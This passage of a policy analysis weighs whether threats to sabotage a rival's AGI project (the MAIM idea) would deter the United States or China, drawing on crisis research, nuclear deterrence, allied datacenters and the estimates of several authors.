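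A developer can also make its project harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States deter conflict by making its AI sector more resilient. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend nearly the opposite, because MAIM works only if projects remain vulnerable. They also argue that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind.

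Mueller partly agrees with them about cost. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he warns that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. He also notes that low odds of success discourage an attack only if trying has a downside. A state with little to lose may still try a cyberattack that will probably fail. A well-protected developer should therefore expect frequent minor sabotage, which it can probably survive without stopping its project.

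### Nuclear weapons on both sides

Fearon's chapter in the same volume covers what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for nuclear deterrence. He compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

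His example is North Korea. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads and a much larger economy, but neither has noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. This is close to the AI case, since the United States was also demanding that a nuclear-armed state give up a technology it considered vital.

A state that attacked an AI project would have to be the first to raise the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the developer could deter that attack. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

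Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. This answers the objection that the threatener might be unable to retaliate, but not the objection that the developer might retaliate if attacked.

To show that a deterrent threat can be vague, they point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if those hints deter cyberattacks, they would probably also deter some of the attacks that MAIM requires.

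Covert sabotage is less likely to lead to war, because the developer may not know whom to blame. But an anonymous attack is a poor way to show a developer that it has crossed a line, because the developer doesn't know whose demands it is supposed to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the attacker. That is true only if the sole purpose is to make projects fail, and they also hope that early, limited attacks will serve as warnings.

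Nuclear weapons on both sides therefore make an open attack less likely and a threat of one less believable, but we can infer much less from them about hidden sabotage.

### Stakes that rise together

In a crisis over AI, the threatener's main stake is avoiding permanent inferiority. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and that a state with sole control of it might even overcome nuclear deterrence. A government that believed this would accept great risks to stop a rival from gaining that control.

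Fearon doubts that AI would let a state escape nuclear deterrence. The state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody can test in advance. The other side could answer a better defense by smuggling bombs into the country or hiding them on the seabed. His argument depends more on how many countermeasures the other side has than on how intelligent the AI is.

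If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect its most important interests with nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to attack. But Mueller points out that deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and leaders may believe that nuclear weapons would not protect those interests.

There is little evidence about what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw AI as a gradual competition and did not expect a sudden, decisive disadvantage. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow closely behind and copy American advances, in which case sabotaging those advances would be self-defeating. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will come to see an American monopoly on superintelligence as near-total disempowerment, but that is a personal judgment.

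The gap of several months doesn't settle the question either. Wildeford and Delaney take it as a sign that no country may ever gain a large lead. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, replies that the same gap in time could become a much larger gap in capability if progress sped up. A six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable if AI capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

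Whatever convinces the threatener that a project could be decisive should convince the developer too. The developer then expects to gain more by finishing, and to suffer more harm if it stops and its rival finishes first. The table extends the earlier example in which the attack also does heavy damage outside the AI project.

| Situation | Value of finishing | Value of stopping | Value if attacked | Chance of attack needed to deter |
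|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stakes | 100 | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| High stakes, and the rival continues if the developer stops | 200 | −100 | −200 | 75% |
| High stakes, but the rival stops if the developer stops | 200 | 0 | −200 | 50% |

Higher stakes make the threatener more willing to attack, but they also mean the developer must think an attack more likely before it is deterred. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger. Stakes this high are therefore a reason to take the threat seriously, but not to expect it to work. The last row suggests the threatener could offset the second effect by limiting its own project as well.

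### Which past conduct carries over

No state has a record of enforcing, or failing to enforce, a threat against a rival's AI project. A developer would have to judge whether a threat would be carried out by looking at how the threatening state has acted on other issues. Crisis research suggests that the best guide is how that state has acted toward the same opponent on a similar issue.

By that standard, the closest precedent is the Soviet Union's restraint toward China's nuclear weapons program in 1969. American attacks on Iran since 2025 show that American leaders will use force against a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

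Verbal warnings have a worse record. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so the United States might mistake a serious one for a bluff. Mueller finds many examples from the past decade of American and Russian leaders who didn't carry out their threats.

MIRI asks why states haven't already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Perhaps no project has alarmed them enough. But each time a rival releases a more capable model and no state responds, it has a little more reason to expect no response next time. Research on past disputes found that states that give way face more challenges afterward, and a government that tolerates a long series of small advances may build up a similar record of giving way without ever deciding to.

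The wars of 2026 may have changed expectations in the other direction. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as unacceptable. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all since attacked datacenters. But these attacks happened during wars, so they don't show that states would now accept one in peacetime.

On balance, past conduct probably makes an American or Chinese threat slightly less believable. This rating is the least certain, because every precedent differs from the AI case in some important way.

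### Chips and datacenters in allied countries

The developer's alliances matter most in an AI crisis. If some of its hardware is in another country, attacking that hardware means attacking the host country. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese attack on that part of the American supply chain would also be an attack on Taiwan. Conversely, Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector for ordinary military reasons, even if neither was close to a breakthrough.

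Ukraine stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russian strikes. Russia requires companies to store all data in Russia, so Ukraine could reach that data without attacking another country.

This protection can fail. In the Gulf, Iran struck American-owned datacenters in countries that had their own reasons to avoid the war. In October 2026 its security chief warned that datacenters and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that Amazon, Microsoft and other operators can't promise their customers that such strikes won't happen again.

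Threats against a host country may work better than threats against the developer, since the host has less to gain from the project. The Stargate UAE campus, which Iran had explicitly threatened, is now reportedly under review. If the Emirates shrink or move it, that would be an early case of force and threats changing where an AI developer builds. It would not show that force and threats can make a developer stop, because the developer could build elsewhere.

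Allies could also restrain the developer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion would alarm even a developer's allies, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project might reassure China, even if China had no part in it, if America's partners seemed likely to moderate American behavior. Both ideas fit the finding that major-power allies can hold back the states they protect. Here, though, weaker allies would have to restrain a stronger one, and the historical research offers little evidence on whether they can.

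Overall, hardware in allied countries makes an open attack more dangerous and therefore less likely, unless the threatener is already at war with the host or its protector. The effect on a covert cyberattack is probably small.

### A line that both sides can see

Matching the other side's preparations seemed to help defenders in the 58 crises. To do this against an AI project, the threatener needs to see what the developer is doing, and both sides need a similar idea of what would go too far.

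MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the line the developer must not cross. The developer must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI doubts that a ban on fully automated AI research meets these conditions. Such a line also leaves little margin for error, because a developer whose systems can do the research may need very little time to gain a decisive advantage from them.

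Arnold argues that monitoring could fail because governments can count chips and datacenters, but advances in algorithms are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Spies could also raise a false alarm. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Arnold fears that each side would then feel pressure to strike first, knowing that the other felt it too.

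Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this danger to the race to build superintelligence, not to MAIM. States would spy on and misjudge each other anyway, they argue, and MAIM would add talks and inspections that reduce the mistakes. They are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government that has promised to attack when a rival crosses a line has made its own mistakes more dangerous, especially if the talks and inspections never happen. The RAND critics call the possible result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

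False alarms also weaken the threat, because they reduce what a developer gains by complying. In the case with moderate stakes above, a 50 percent chance of attack was enough to deter. Suppose the threatener would also attack a compliant developer by mistake 20 percent of the time. The developer then expects to lose 20 even if it stops, so the chance of attack if it continues has to exceed 60 percent to deter it.

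Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line doesn't have to be precise, since courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. Similarly, Delaney argues that although nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

These examples show that a threat can be vague about the response, or about how serious a violation must be to trigger it. But in each case, the target's action is fairly easy to observe. NATO can see a jet on radar, and everyone notices when a power grid fails. Outsiders may see no comparable sign when a developer moves from AI-assisted research to fully automated research.

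MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, which outsiders could observe much more easily. But both countries already have large AI datacenters, so a strict limit would require them to shut some down. That would turn a deterrent demand into a compellent one, and the developer would lose useful services as well as dangerous research. A limit on further growth would require less of both countries, and compliance might still be easy enough to observe.

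### Something to offer

A firm-but-flexible threatener also has to offer the developer something, most obviously to accept the same limits. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also be willing to slow its own, which would make it easier for the United States to agree. Mueller mentions technology exchanges and greater openness about each side's AI work.

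Such offers are hard to make believable. A leading developer might promise never to use its AI to dominate its rival, and Delaney suggests that it could even train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But once a state had a decisive advantage, no outside pressure could hold it to its promise. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A joint slowdown with regular inspections meets that condition better than a promise about what one side will do once it has that advantage.

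Mazarr would go further and replace the threat with formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. In crisis research terms, this is reassurance without a deterrent threat. It would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack but leave each side with little influence over a rival that decided to race.

An offer of mutual limits is still the most promising way to strengthen a threat against an AI project, because a developer that stopped would gain protection from its rival's project. It also gives the developer's leaders a gain they can point to at home, where Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to describe any concession to a Chinese threat as weakness or surrender to blackmail.

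### When the developer goes ahead anyway

The selection argument also applies to threats against AI projects. Suppose ten developers are considering an intelligence recursion. Six depend on exposed datacenters, and four have hidden or hardened sites and care more about finishing. If a rival clearly threatens in advance to attack any such project, the six may never begin. The rival would then confront only the other four, and might fail to stop any of them. An observer who counted only the open confrontations would conclude that the threat never works, even though it prevented six of the ten projects.

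A developer that proceeds despite a clear threat therefore probably thinks the project is worth suffering an attack, doubts that the attack will come, or expects to survive it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, other states can be confident of its hostile intentions. Those states could also infer that their threats are unlikely to stop the rival and that its project would be harder to attack than most.

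This applies only if the developer knew about the threat and took it seriously when starting the project. Current projects began without such a threat, and Mazarr saw little sign in early 2026 that either government was thinking in these terms. The developer would therefore learn something new from the first serious threat, as Germany did from Roosevelt's warships over Venezuela. That threat might be more likely to work than later ones against developers that had already allowed for them. But if it came after automated research had begun, it would be compellence rather than deterrence.

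Delaney makes the only explicit estimate of whether MAIM would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that, if so, it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result would be 15 percent if each figure were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

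Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent, which makes the estimate less reliable because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate. If China acts only when it expects the United States to back down, the second figure should be lower and the last should be higher than 60 percent. The estimate is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. It isn't comparable with the historical estimates for two major powers, which range from 11 to 70 percent depending on how the defender bargains.

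The table rates each factor for a threat between the United States and China. "Raises" and "lowers" refer to the chance that the developer stops because of the threat.

| Factor | What it would consist of | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local balance | Ability to disable datacenters, chips and power for months | Raises; less so if the developer disperses or hardens its sites and copies its models | High that an attack would do damage, low that it would halt the project |
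| Nuclear weapons | Both sides have them | Lowers, because an open attack is less believable | Moderate |
| Threatener's stakes | Fear of permanent inferiority | Raises | Moderate; depends on what its leaders believe |
| Developer's stakes | Value of finishing, and fear that the rival will finish first | Lowers | Moderate |
| Past conduct | Restraint toward nuclear programs, unenforced warnings | Slightly lowers | Low |
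| Alliances | Chips and datacenters in allied countries | Lowers for open attacks; worried allies could restrain the developer | Low to moderate |
| Matching the developer's steps | Graduated responses tied to a visible line | Raises if both sides can see the line; otherwise may provoke a mistaken attack | Low |
| Compromise | Mutual limits, with inspections and assurances | Raises | Moderate |
| Plain threat before the project starts | A public warning that the developer understood | Prevents some projects; a bad sign for stopping those that go ahead | Moderate |
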